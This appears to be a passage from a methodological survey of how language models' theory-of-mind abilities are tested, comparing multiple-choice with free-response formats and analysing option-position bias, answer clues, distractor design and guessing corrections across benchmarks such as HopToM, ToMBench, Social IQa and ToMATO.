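Researchers began using both formats together to test language models a few years ago. FANToM (Kim et al., 2023) uses 256 conversations that characters leave and rejoin, missing part of what the others say. Its questions come in multiple-choice, free-form and list formats. A list question might ask for every character who knows a certain fact. This falls between choosing and producing, because the names are all in the story but the model has to put the list together itself. With four characters there are 16 possible lists, including the empty one, so a random guess is less likely to be right than on a question with four options.

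TactfulToM, the test about white lies, has a similar design. When the models had to explain why a character told the lie, DeepSeek-V3 scored 75% with options, Qwen2.5-72B 57%, GPT-4o 54% and Llama-3.3-70B 46%. Their free answers scored between 10% and 36%, depending on the model and the scorer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the options inflate accuracy. The options probably do, but matching each free answer to the nearest option adds errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop also can't be compared with one in people, because the 12 people who took the test answered this question only as multiple choice. Judging by the Eyes Test, their scores might also have dropped without options.

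HopToM, the test from *Beyond Belief Nesting*, allows a cleaner comparison of the two formats. It asks about beliefs nested up to five deep, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. Most answers are short and name one state of affairs, so grading them takes less judgement than grading an explanation of a white lie. Four models answered the same 900 questions in both formats. Each multiple-choice question has seven options: the correct answer, five distractors and "I don't know", which is never correct. The distractors are other states from the story, so they can include the cake's real location or the answer to a question with fewer levels of nesting.

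The third column of figures in the table gives the score a model would get if it knew the same answers as in the open-ended version and guessed at random among the seven options for the rest. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Open-ended | Seven options | Open-ended plus guessing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2 | 30.0 | 45.3 | 0.0002 |
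| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2 | 44.0 | 43.6 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0 | 92.4 | 43.4 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The p-values compare the first two columns with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions a model got right in one format and wrong in the other. If the format made no difference, the model should have got about half of these right in each format. The test treats the 900 questions as independent, but they are 90 questions in ten variants each, with different names, settings and wording. A model that fails one variant will probably fail several of the others, so the true p-values are larger. This hardly matters for Claude, but it makes DeepSeek's six-point loss less certain than it looks.

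Gemini's gain is almost exactly what guessing would produce. GPT-6 Sol's average hardly moved, but the two formats often gave different results on the same question. A net gain of 26 questions with a p-value of 0.12 implies that roughly 270 of the 900 changed between right and wrong, though some would have changed if the model had taken the same version twice.

Claude's jump of 58 points is much harder to explain. By the elimination formula, leaving out "I don't know", Claude could score 92% only by rejecting about 97% of the wrong options. A model that can reject distractors such as the cake's real location this reliably must either be doing most of the reasoning or be using some clue in the option lists. Perhaps the options prompted Claude to reason in writing where it otherwise answered at once, but that would explain only part of the jump. On the questions that really need every layer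 of belief, Claude scored 60% when told to reason step by step without options, compared with 89% with them.

Which model scores highest depends on the answer format. GPT-6 Sol leads by 19 points when the test gives no answer options, but trails Claude by 34 points when it does.

### How options help on deeply nested questions

The HopToM team also examined the internals of two smaller open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Providing answer options raised Gemma's score from 33% to 45% and Qwen's from 25% to 37%. Guessing at random whenever they did not know the answer would have raised their scores to about 43% and 36%, so these gains alone are weak evidence that the models eliminated wrong options.

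For better evidence, the researchers blocked the model's access to one paragraph of the story at a time and measured, in nats, how much less likely its original answer became. A drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. When the models answered correctly without options, hiding the paragraph that settles the question led to a drop of 16.9 nats for Gemma and 12.5 for Qwen. With options, the drops were 9.0 and 4.0. Hiding only the line with the correct option led to a drop of 1.6 to 1.7 nats. On fifth-order questions, hiding the deciding paragraph led to a drop of only about one nat for Qwen, so its correct answers there barely depended on that paragraph. The researchers consider this consistent with elimination.

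Some of the fall is simply arithmetic. A model that guesses among seven letters without the deciding paragraph still gives the right one a probability of about 1/7, which is only two nats below certainty. Without it, a free answer can become millions of times less likely. But the deciding paragraph was still the most influential for about three quarters of the correct multiple-choice answers, so the models were mostly using the story and the options together.

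### Matching a free answer to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose a method they call answer matching, which removes the options but keeps most of the convenience of a key. The model answers the question in its own words. A second model then receives the question, the free answer and a reference answer, which can be the old key, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is usually easier than the task of an LLM judge without a reference, which has to work out the correct answer itself.

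They first tested it on competition mathematics, where software can check free answers reliably. They measured agreement with the software by Scott's π, which is

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 as a judge without the reference and 0.98 with it, and a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 0.97 with it. Multiple-choice results on the same problems scored only 0.26. Most of the disagreements were problems that the model got right with options and wrong without them.

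They also compared the methods on two general-knowledge and science tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, where people had to check the free-form answers. Good matching models agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points without answer options, and several models changed rank on both tests.

These results apply only to questions with one correct answer, however it is worded. More than half of the original questions had several correct answers or were too vague to answer without their options, so Chandak and colleagues removed them. Theory-of-mind tests would probably lose many items too. "Where will Sally look for the marble?" works without options, but "How does Xiao Hong persuade her father?" has many good answers, and a matcher with the noise-control research as its only reference answer would mark nearly all of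 them wrong. More reference answers would help, but only with answers that someone had anticipated. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once.

### What each format can show

Answer options can clarify a vague question. Some of the people who typed labels for the cartoon faces wrote "smirking", "sleepy" or "asking permission". These were sensible descriptions, but the researchers wanted an emotion, and a list of emotions would have made that obvious. In the salt story, someone could answer "What does he really want to say?" by saying that his partner is a careless cook. The four options show how much detail the question calls for. This clarification matters as much for language models as for people. The argument that options require less verbal skill matters less for large language models, because they produce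 text easily.

A high multiple-choice score is good evidence that a respondent can tell the key from the distractors offered, but weaker evidence that the respondent would have thought of the key without seeing the options. A chatbot usually needs this second ability when someone asks what a friend meant by an odd remark, because people do not usually list possible readings. A high score on free answers is better evidence of that ability, as long as the marking is sound and the model has not seen the items before. A low score on free answers is harder to interpret, since the question may have been vague or the marking too strict. Providing options rules out some of these explanations for a low score, but the key may still be wrong, or a distractor may mislead a respondent who would otherwise have answered correctly.

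Comparisons between people and models need the same format on both sides. The 20 people who answered part of HopToM scored 39%, but they had to type their answers and could not reread the stories. Claude's scores of 92% with options and 34% without them therefore don't show whether it is better or worse than people at this task.

The most informative design asks the same questions in multiple-choice and free-response form and compares the results item by item. If a model picks the right motive for a white lie but cannot name it without the options, the options probably supplied something the model lacked, provided the question was clear and the marking fair. People have to take the free-response version first, because they would otherwise remember the wording of the options. A language model can take the two versions in either order if each is given in a separate conversation.

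## Preferences for option letters and positions

The order of the options in a multiple-choice item shouldn't affect the answer. In the salt item, the correct answer is option C, the hint that dinner is short of salt, and a model that understands the hint should still pick that answer if it moves to A. A model has an option bias if its choice depends on an option's letter or position instead of its content.

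Some researchers check whether a model prefers one letter over a whole test, for example by answering "A" too often. Others count how many answers change when they reorder the options. These measures can give different results, because a model that leans towards A on some difficult items and towards B, C or D on others would change many answers without favouring any letter overall.

A model's preference can be for an option's letter or for its place in the list. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the two in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They measured the model's accuracy separately for items whose correct answer was A, B, C or D. On MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, the standard deviation of the four accuracies was 5.5 points. It was 5.1 when they scrambled the letters, so that the first option might be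 labelled D, and 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its choice. So this model's bias came mostly from the letters, though some other models kept a clear bias without them. Tests nearly always put A first, so an ordinary score can't separate the two effects. From here on, "a preference for A" covers both.

### How a preference turns into marks

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, choosing letter r with probability w_r. If a share m_r of the keys are at letter r, the expected score is

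k + (1 − k) × (sum of w_r × m_r over the letters)

When a test has four options and the correct answers are spread evenly across them, guessing gives an expected accuracy of 1/4, whichever letters the model prefers. Suppose a model answers 60% of the items correctly without guessing and guesses on the rest, choosing A 55% of the time and each other letter 15% of the time. Its expected score is 70% if the correct answers are spread evenly, but 72.4% if 40% of them are at A and 20% are at each other letter. It would score 82% if every correct answer were A, and 66% if every correct answer were D.

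Zheng and colleagues tested models on MMLU with every correct answer moved to the same position. LLaMA-30B, an early open model, scored 53.1% with the answers in their original positions, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the stronger model, scored 65.3% with every correct answer at A, lower than LLaMA-30B.

Uneven answer keys also occur outside planned experiments. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) notes that some open-source testing software puts the correct answer at A by default. In the questions that *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) gave to a medical model, A was correct 32.2% of the time, so a respondent who always answered A would have beaten the nominal chance level by seven percentage points. After seeing a few worked examples, the model chose A on 76% of the questions.

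Models that write test items also place the correct answers unevenly. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models often put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C, while nearly all underuse D. When a model has written most of an item bank, as GPT-5.1 did for CogToM, the options therefore need to be shuffled before release.

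Moving the correct answers to letters that a model rarely chooses is a poor remedy. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, moved them to the positions that Claude 3 Haiku chose least, and its MMLU score fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. They propose placing each correct answer at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the model's preferences. A preference for certain letters then can't raise a guesser's expected score above chance, but it can lower it. The guesser who chooses A 55% of the time would get only 18% of its guesses right under this scheme, compared with 25% for a guesser without a preference. If the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters, both would be expected to get 25%.

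### Flip rate and positional skew

When correct answers are spread evenly across the option positions, a preference for one letter or position no longer raises scores on average, but it still affects individual answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) measures this effect by asking each item once for every rotation of its options. A four-option item appears in the orders ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA, where the letters stand for the original options, so every option appears in every position once.

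In the salt item, a model that always picks the hint answers C, D, A and B in turn. A model that always picks the reminder to buy ingredients answers D, A, B and C, and is wrong every time. Both choose each letter once. This holds for any stable item, meaning one on which the model picks the same content every time, right or wrong, so stable items can't make the overall letter counts uneven.

On flipping items, the content a model chooses changes when the options are reordered. In an example from Ok and colleagues, a small model, Phi-3-mini, was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A in all four rotations, choosing heat, electrical, solar and light in turn, so it was right only in the original order. When heat was at B or C, the model gave it a probability of 44% and gave the option at A 56%.

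Let F be the flip rate, the share of items that flip, and let g_r be the share of the flipping items' answers that fall on letter r. Stable items, a share 1 − F of the total, put a quarter of their answers on each letter. The share of all answers on letter r is then

f_r = (1 − F)/4 + F × g_r

Subtracting 1/4 from both sides gives

f_r − 1/4 = F × (g_r − 1/4)

Every letter's deviation from a quarter is F times its deviation among the flipping items, so the same is true of the standard deviations:

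SD(f) = F × SD(g)

SD(g), the positional skew, measures how unevenly the answers to flipping items are spread across the letters. None of this requires the answer key. The two invented models below have the same SD(f) for different reasons.

| | Flip rate | Flipping items' answers on A/B/C/D | Positional skew | All answers on A/B/C/D | SD of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.2 | 55/15/15/15% | 0.173 | 31/23/23/23% | 0.035 |
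| Model Y | 0.4 | 40/20/20/20% | 0.087 | 31/23/23/23% | 0.035 |

For Model X, the skew is the square root of (0.30² + 3 × 0.10²)/4, and for Model Y it is the square root of (0.15² + 3 × 0.05²)/4. The models have identical overall letter shares, so counting letters would not distinguish them. Model Y changes its answer on twice as many items as Model X but leans less strongly towards A when it does. Its accuracy could also vary more between rotations. Stable items score the same in every rotation, so accuracy in any two rotations can differ by at most the flip rate, which is 20 points for Model X and 40 for Model Y.

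The identity depends on balanced orders. In a few random shuffles, a stable choice may appear under A twice and never under D. With random sets of four orders, Ok and colleagues found that the product typically differed from the actual standard deviation by about a sixth, although a correction based on the stable items removes this error.

A bank like ToMBench, which mixes yes/no items with four-option ones, needs separate figures for each kind. On yes/no items, a model that always answers "yes" will give the same answer when the options are reordered, so reordering will not reveal its bias towards that word.

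### What changes each factor

Ok and colleagues applied these measures to 41 versions of open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks, none of which tests theory of mind. The flip rate fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). The skew was only weakly correlated with accuracy (−0.33) and followed each model's general preference for certain letters.

Part of the link between flips and accuracy is arithmetic. A flipping item produces at least one wrong answer over its K rotations, so the flip rate can't exceed K × (1 − accuracy). A model with 95% accuracy on four-option items can flip on at most 20% of them. At 75% accuracy or below, this limit no longer constrains the flip rate, yet the correlation among those results was still −0.88. Flips were concentrated on items where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities, so a slight preference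 for a letter could decide the answer.

One of the two kinds of repair the study compared is prior correction, which assumes that the probability of answering with a letter is proportional to the product of the model's standing preference for that letter and its belief in the content beside it. The tester rotates the options of a small sample of items, 5% in this study, and averages the logarithms of each letter's probabilities. Because each option's content has appeared under every letter, it contributes equally to all the averages, and the differences between them show the preference. The tester then divides the letter probabilities on the other items by these preferences. If a model gives A 56% and B 44%, but its standing preferences for them are 40% and 20%, the corrected values are 1.4 and 2.2, so the corrected answer is B.

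The other repair aggregates answers from two orders of the options. The tester asks each item in one order and in its reverse, multiplies the two probabilities the model gives each option, and picks the option with the largest product. This cancels a preference that declines steadily from A to D, because an option that gains from being at A in one order loses from being at D in the other. It does not cancel a preference for the outer letters A and D over B and C, because the outer options stay at outer letters when the order is reversed.

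The table shows average results on items with at least three options. The accuracy range is how much a model's accuracy changes when all the correct answers are placed under one letter and then under another.

| | Change in flip rate | Change in skew | Accuracy range (points) | Model pairs that swap rank between rotations | Change in stable wrong items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | 16.7 | 15.4% | – |
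| Prior correction | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.3 |
| Order and reverse | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | 10.6% | +6.2 |
| Both | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | 10.6% | +6.6 |

Prior correction and combining an order with its reverse do about equally well when measured by the accuracy range. Only combining the orders reduces the number of models that swap places in the ranking, probably because it reduces the number of unstable answers. Prior correction mainly changes which options the unstable answers fall on.

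However, a model can be consistently wrong. On ToMBench's imitation items, a model that picked the sunflower in every rotation would have a flip rate of zero but be wrong every time. Of the items that stopped flipping under the second repair, 39% settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other, so the repair mostly exposed a mistake that some option orders had hidden. Average accuracy still rose by 2.8 points.

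### ToMBench's five shuffles

To address this problem, Chen and colleagues shuffled each item's options five times for eight of their ten models and counted the most frequent choice as the answer. They used a single round for the two versions of GPT-4, because a pilot had shown "very consistent answers across different option orders".

The shuffling does stop a model from benefiting when correct answers are unevenly spread across the letters. A model that always answers A would choose whichever option the shuffle put there, so the correct answer would win the vote no more often than any other option. But five orders can't put each of four options in every position equally often, so the remaining errors on each item depend on chance. Four rotations would be balanced and take fewer runs, but the vote would occasionally tie.

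The vote also changes what the score means. If a model picks the correct answer to a yes/no item with probability 0.6 in each shuffle, independently of the others, that answer wins a vote of five 68% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, it wins 32% of the time. Voting therefore makes results on uncertain items more consistently right or wrong, which raises the score of a model whose uncertain answers are mostly right. *MotiveBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about people's motives, instead averages the scores from six option orders that together put the correct answer in every position. An average estimates how well the model does in one attempt, so it is more comparable with the scores of ToMBench's students, who answered each item once.

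Using one round for GPT-4 probably made little difference if the pilot was right, but it made the comparison less even, because GPT-4 lost any benefit of the vote and its score could still depend on where the correct answers were placed. Its best average score, 75.3%, doesn't rule out a high flip rate, since nearly every four-option item could flip at that level of accuracy. If the flip rate was under 10%, though, no rotation could have closed the ten-point gap to the students or erased GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, which was larger than ten points.

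A pilot in one language may not be enough for a bilingual test. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved all the correct answers to each letter in turn and measured the range in accuracy for models told to think step by step. GPT-5.2's range was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's was 1.5 and 2.2, so the gap between languages varies by model, and a tester would have to check both languages to find it.

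### How much order still matters for strong models

For the best reasoning models, option order often has little effect on the total score. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models 1,037 five-option questions from the American law school admission test, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. All eight wrote out long reasoning before answering. For the six larger models, shuffling changed whether the answer was correct on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions, and none of these models' accuracy changed by more than 0.3 points. For the two small models, it did so on 25% and 30% of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

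This balance alone doesn't show that the small models answered at random rather than by position, as Ku concludes. A model that defaults to A gains the questions whose correct answers move to A and loses those whose correct answers move away. If the correct answers are evenly spread across the letters in both orders, the two groups are about the same size. Ku's other results are better evidence. The models' letter counts did not differ significantly from even, and when the small models answered each question five times, they gave the same answer every time on only 35% and 45% of the questions. Much of the change would therefore have happened without any shuffling.

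The larger models also had very few chances to flip, because they answered nearly every question correctly. Ku's figures imply that GPT-5 missed about 15 questions in at least one order, and its result changed on five of them. The smallest model missed about 600 in at least one order, and its result changed on roughly half. These proportions, about a third and a half, differ much less than the overall flip rates. GPT-5's stability on the law test is therefore weak evidence that it would be stable on harder material, such as ToMBench-Hard, where o3 scored 59%.

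Ok and colleagues made a more direct comparison using three recent OpenAI models, which had to answer MMLU items with a single letter. They asked the items with the options in one order, repeated that order, and then tried the other rotations.

| | Answers that changed when the same order was repeated | Answers that changed in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
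| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the option order changed than when the same prompt was repeated. Without that comparison, its flip rate of 34% over four rotations would look like severe order sensitivity.

Reasoning before answering usually reduces position bias. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4's accuracy range on English MMLU fell from 8.1 points to 1.5 when the prompt asked it to think step by step, and they call models with extended reasoning "nearly immune" to position bias. But MMLU questions have a correct answer that careful reasoning can find. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models on economic choices without a correct answer. Written reasoning strengthened the position bias in three of them, and in the fourth it reversed the bias and made it stronger.

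Strong models can also show order effects when the judgement is difficult. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell original machine-learning research from a version with a planted flaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible position effects. In 92% of the cases where it chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw. These correct choices were therefore not just lucky guesses, and the order seems to have affected whether the model noticed the flaw at all.

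In many social items, two options are almost equally plausible. When Xinxin hides her stomach ache, "sad" and "scared" are both reasonable answers, and a slight preference for a letter could decide between them. Such a preference is much less likely to decide the answer to "Where will Sally look?" I expect the order of the options to matter more on the disputed items than on the false-belief stories, even for a model whose answers are stable on average.

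### What to report

People who write a question bank should shuffle the options and publish how many correct answers fall on each letter. Anyone testing a model can then run every rotation of the options and report the average accuracy, flip rate and positional skew separately for each language and number of options. They should count flips before any vote, because a vote over a fixed set of orders leaves one answer per item and hides the flips. They can also report the share of items the model gets wrong in every rotation, since rotating the options does not fix those mistakes.

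One order needs a second run to show how often answers change when the order stays the same. This makes five runs in total for four-option items. If that is too expensive, a random sample of items is enough. With 400 items and a true flip rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points.

Worked examples in the prompt also need balanced keys. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, made questions and options out of random words, so that an unbiased model should score about 25%. When the keys in the examples had the same letter as the keys in the test, some models scored above 95% by following the pattern. Replacing the letters with identical dashes and having the models write out their chosen option brought several of them close to chance. On real benchmarks, the same change cut the variance in accuracy across key positions to about a third, with little loss of accuracy.

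A drop in accuracy after reordering can come from a preference for a letter, but the model may also have memorized the item in its published order. Reordering cannot reveal a clue in the wording of an option, because the wording moves with the option.

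## Clues in the options and lucky guesses

People who write test items tend to put more work into the correct option than into the wrong ones, which often leaves clues. The correct option may be longer, milder in tone or closer to the words of the story. These clues are shortcuts, because a model can use them to find the correct option without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. A model that relies on them can still have a flip rate of zero.

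### A faux pas item and its repair

In an invented example, Priya makes soup for an office lunch. Daniel arrives late, tries some and tells her, "I'd take this back to the shop." The question is why Daniel says this to Priya.

- A. To be cruel.
- B. Because he has no idea that Priya made the soup for the office lunch herself, so he does not expect his remark to hurt her.
- C. He hates everyone he works with.
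- D. Soup is a starter.

A respondent can identify the correct answer, B, without reading the story. B is longer than the other three options together, and it is the only one that mentions Priya. Its wording is measured, while A and C describe Daniel as malicious. D doesn't grammatically answer a "why" question. A respondent who has read the story can also find B by matching words, because "Priya", "soup" and "office lunch" all appear in it.

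A repaired version could have these options:

- A. He thinks that Priya bought the soup.
- B. He thinks that Priya dislikes the soup.
- C. He thinks that Priya cannot hear him.
- D. He thinks that Priya wants his advice.

The correct answer is now A. Every option has seven words, begins the same way and attributes a belief about Priya to Daniel. To choose A, a respondent has to connect the shop Daniel mentions with what he doesn't know about the soup.

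A feature such as option length helps a respondent guess only if it correlates with correctness across the whole set of items. One item whose correct answer is the longest option does no harm if wrong options are the longest in plenty of other items. Word overlap between the story and an option can even mislead. In the ToMBench item about the robot on a space station, the story compares the robot's movements to flowers swaying in the wind, and the sunflower option, which is wrong, repeats the phrase.

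### The choices-only test

A choices-only test is a simple way to look for clues in the options. Researchers give a model the options without the story or question and count how often it picks the key. If the model does clearly better than chance, the options must contain some information about the key.

That information is not always a flaw. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling, because the other three are hard to dispose of, and answer that question. In the second case, the model has used much of the knowledge the item was meant to test.

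BenchMarker, a toolkit that also searches the web for copies of test items, tries to separate the two cases. It gives three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) only the options. Each model reasons step by step, chooses an answer and then guesses the original question. A majority vote combines their results, and an LLM judge compares the guessed question with the real one. BenchMarker counts an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the key but guessed a different question.

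The distinction matters a lot on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The models solved 83% of its items from the options alone, but only 6% of the items counted as having shortcuts. GPT-5, the judge, agreed with human labels on 82% of the items in a validation set, where always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64%.

The objection to the choices-only test is weaker for stories than for general knowledge. Someone who works out that a question is about recycling still has to know what people can recycle, but working out that a question is about where Sally will look doesn't tell them where she left the marble. In the repaired soup item, a model could guess from the options that somebody made a rude remark about soup, and that the usual misunderstanding in such stories is about who made it. It could then pick the correct answer without having read what Daniel said. The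 model would be relying on how these stories usually go, not on a flaw in the wording of the options. A high choices-only score on a theory-of-mind test is therefore a concern even when the guessed questions match the real ones.

### What BenchMarker found in Social IQa

Social IQa is a set of questions about everyday social situations, written by crowdworkers, with three options each. Balepur and colleagues audited 1,000 of them. The models solved 52% from the options alone, compared with a chance level of 33%, and 23% of the items counted as having shortcuts. (The paper's introduction gives 21%, for a dataset it calls "ScholarIQA". This looks like a slip, since the results section and the detailed tables have 23% for Social IQa.)

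Lucky guesses could account for much of that 23%. A model that learns nothing from the options will still pick the key a third of the time. When it does, it will usually have guessed the wrong question, so BenchMarker will record a shortcut. The models missed 48% of the items, and a blind guess among three options is wrong two times out of three. If they guessed blindly whenever they could not work out the question, they guessed on 72% of the items and picked the key by luck on 24%. Their guesses were probably not all blind, and the vote among three models makes this estimate rough, but the 23% is not good evidence of clues in the options.

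Ten models that saw the complete items averaged 80% both on items with shortcuts and on items without them. This also suggests that the shortcuts were either not real or not useful, since otherwise the models would probably have scored higher on the items that had them.

BenchMarker's third check, for writing errors, found much more. Language models compared each item with 19 rules from a 2006 study of nursing exams. Some rules forbid clues, such as a correct answer that repeats words from the question, options of unequal length, or implausible wrong answers. Others forbid sources of confusion, such as vague wording or a second correct answer. In one of the paper's examples of unnecessary text, a story about Alex taking Sasha's daughter to the playground is followed by the remark that "the two" were good friends in the same class. The question is what Sasha will want to do next. The friendship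 doesn't help answer that, and it isn't obvious which two people are friends.

In Social IQa, 95% of the items were flagged for breaking at least two rules. Some of these flags could be false alarms, because each item went through 19 checks. If each check wrongly flagged 5% of sound items, independently of the others, about a quarter of sound items would get at least two flags. But only 25% of the SAT mathematics questions in the same audit had that many, so false alarms can't explain most of the 95% unless the judges make many more mistakes on social stories than on mathematics.

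The ten models had an average accuracy of 0.79 on the items with at least two writing errors and 0.97 on the others. The gap is 18 percentage points, which the paper's table lists as a relative increase of 22.42 per cent. The 0.97 comes from only about 50 items, but its standard error is two or three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A more plausible explanation is that simple situations are easier both to describe clearly and to answer questions about. If so, some of the gap would remain even if somebody rewrote the bad items well.

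The badly written items in Social IQa were harder for models than the others, so confusing wording seems to lower scores more than clues raise them. If the errors had mostly given away the correct answer, those items would have been easier.

Repairs can introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, has extra distractors written by language models. By BenchMarker's count, 10% of MMLU items have more than one correct answer, compared with 22% of MMLU-Pro items. In one item about how an element's atomic number changes, the key is "zero", but the distractor "does not change" is also correct. Adding "He thinks that the soup came from a shop" to the soup item would be the same kind of mistake. When Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rewrite TruthfulQA items to remove their errors, the share with at least two errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items had a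 new error.

### Measuring clues across an item bank

Clues can also be measured without a choices-only test, by checking whether simple features of the options predict which one is correct. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Z be a feature of an option, such as its length or its word overlap with the story, and let Y record whether the option is correct. The mutual information is

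I(Z;Y) = sum over z and y of p(z,y) × log[p(z,y) / (p(z) × p(y))]

To put it on a scale from 0 to 1, they divide it by the entropy of Y, which is the uncertainty about correctness before anyone looks at the feature:

I(Z;Y) / H(Y), where H(Y) = −sum over y of p(y) × log p(y)

A result of 0 means the feature reveals nothing about correctness, and 1 means it reveals everything. Zhong and colleagues average the results over the features and treat a bank as prone to shortcuts if the average is at least 0.15.

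That threshold is quite lenient. Suppose every item has four options and the key is the longest option in half of the items. If the feature is whether an option is the longest of its four, the options fall into these shares:

| | Key | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Longest | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Not longest | 0.125 | 0.625 |

With base-2 logarithms, the mutual information is 0.074 and the entropy is 0.811, so the normalised score is only 0.09. Yet a respondent who always picked the longest option would score 50%, twice the chance level. That strategy would have to score about 57% before the feature's normalised score reached 0.15. If that score were averaged with the score of a second feature that revealed nothing, the strategy would have to score about 70% for the average to reach 0.15.

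Zhong and colleagues' other check would catch this case. A language model proposes simple rules, which can be about the options or the story templates, and a program tests each rule on items the model hasn't seen. A rule counts as a shortcut if it beats both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. The rule "pick the longest option" would beat chance by 25 points.

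Four of the eight datasets they audited failed at least one of the two checks. FANToM tests models on conversations that characters leave and rejoin. In its two-option questions about facts, they found that whenever one option contains the phrase "does not provide", as in a claim that the text does not provide the information, the other option is always correct. These questions test reading rather than theory of mind.

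### ToMATO's distractors

*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) does not need specially written distractors. Two copies of Llama-3-70B-Instruct play characters in a conversation. Before each line of dialogue, the model writes a thought in brackets, beginning with a phrase such as "I feel" or "I think that she feels". Neither character sees the other's thoughts. The respondent reads only the dialogue and is asked what a character thought or felt at a particular moment. The correct answer is the thought recorded at that moment, and the three distractors are thoughts the same character had at other points in the conversation.

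The options therefore share an author, a personality and usually an opening phrase. Shinoda and colleagues chose this method partly because wrong options that people write tend to be shorter than correct ones. The method also balances the wording of the options. Each character speaks seven times, with one recorded thought each time. If there is a question about each thought, every thought is the correct answer once and a wrong option in an average of three of the other six questions. It is therefore correct a quarter of the times it appears, which is the chance level, whatever its wording. The balance is only approximate in practice, because the researchers removed questions that failed a later check.

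To see how well this worked, they looked for words that appear in correct options unusually often or unusually rarely. If a word occurs in n options and a share p of those are correct, then

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the share expected by chance. They counted a word as biased if z was at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. By this measure, 1.16% of the vocabulary was biased in ToMATO, 3.34% in Social IQa, 4.49% in FANToM and 6.04% in ToMBench.

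ToMATO has the lowest figure, but none of them is alarming. Even if no word were really linked to correctness, about 5% of common words would pass this threshold by chance. Some rare words can't reach it, because with four options a word that occurs only once has a z of at most 1.73. The figures also don't show how many marks a model could earn from the biased words, so ToMBench's 6.04% is weak evidence that its options reveal the correct answers.

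The method leaves one clue to the answer, because a thought often shares words with the line the character speaks next. A program that picks the option with the most words in common with the question scores 36.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. ToMATO nevertheless passed both of Zhong and colleagues' checks.

A distractor taken from a character's recorded thoughts can also be true at the moment in question, since a character who is worried at one point may still be worried two lines later. Shinoda and colleagues kept only questions that both a majority of human annotators and GPT-4o mini judged valid, and people scored 87.3% on a sample. But some questions probably still test whether the respondent can tell when a character had a thought, more than whether the character had it.

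### How much luck adds to a score

If a respondent knows some answers and guesses blindly on the rest, the share it knows is

(score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

The usual correction for guessing subtracts too little when clues in the options make guesses more likely to succeed. GPT-4o mini scored 73.5% on ToMATO. If its guesses were right 25% of the time, the chance level, it answered 65% of the questions without guessing. If it guessed by matching words and was right 36.8% of the time, that share falls to 58%.

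Luck affects scores most when there are few items. Several of ToMBench's 31 abilities have only 20. Guessing blindly on 20 items with four options gives an average score of 25%, but about one in ten blind guessers would score 40% or more. A model's apparent strength in one of these abilities may therefore be only luck.

### Counting whole stories

Asking several questions about each story, and giving credit only if every answer is right, makes it harder to pass by luck. On ToMBench's faux pas stories, a blind guesser would get about 37.5% of the questions right but would get all four right on only about one story in 64. Under this stricter rule, the gap between the students and the best model was 16.2 points instead of 10.1. Chen and colleagues saw the wider gap as a sign that models do not fully understand social situations.

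Giving credit for a story only when every question is answered correctly would lower scores even if nobody guessed. False-belief stories in ToMBench have six questions each. If a respondent answers each one correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of getting all six right is 0.9⁶, or 53%. A careful person who makes occasional slips would therefore score 37 percentage points lower than if each question were scored separately.

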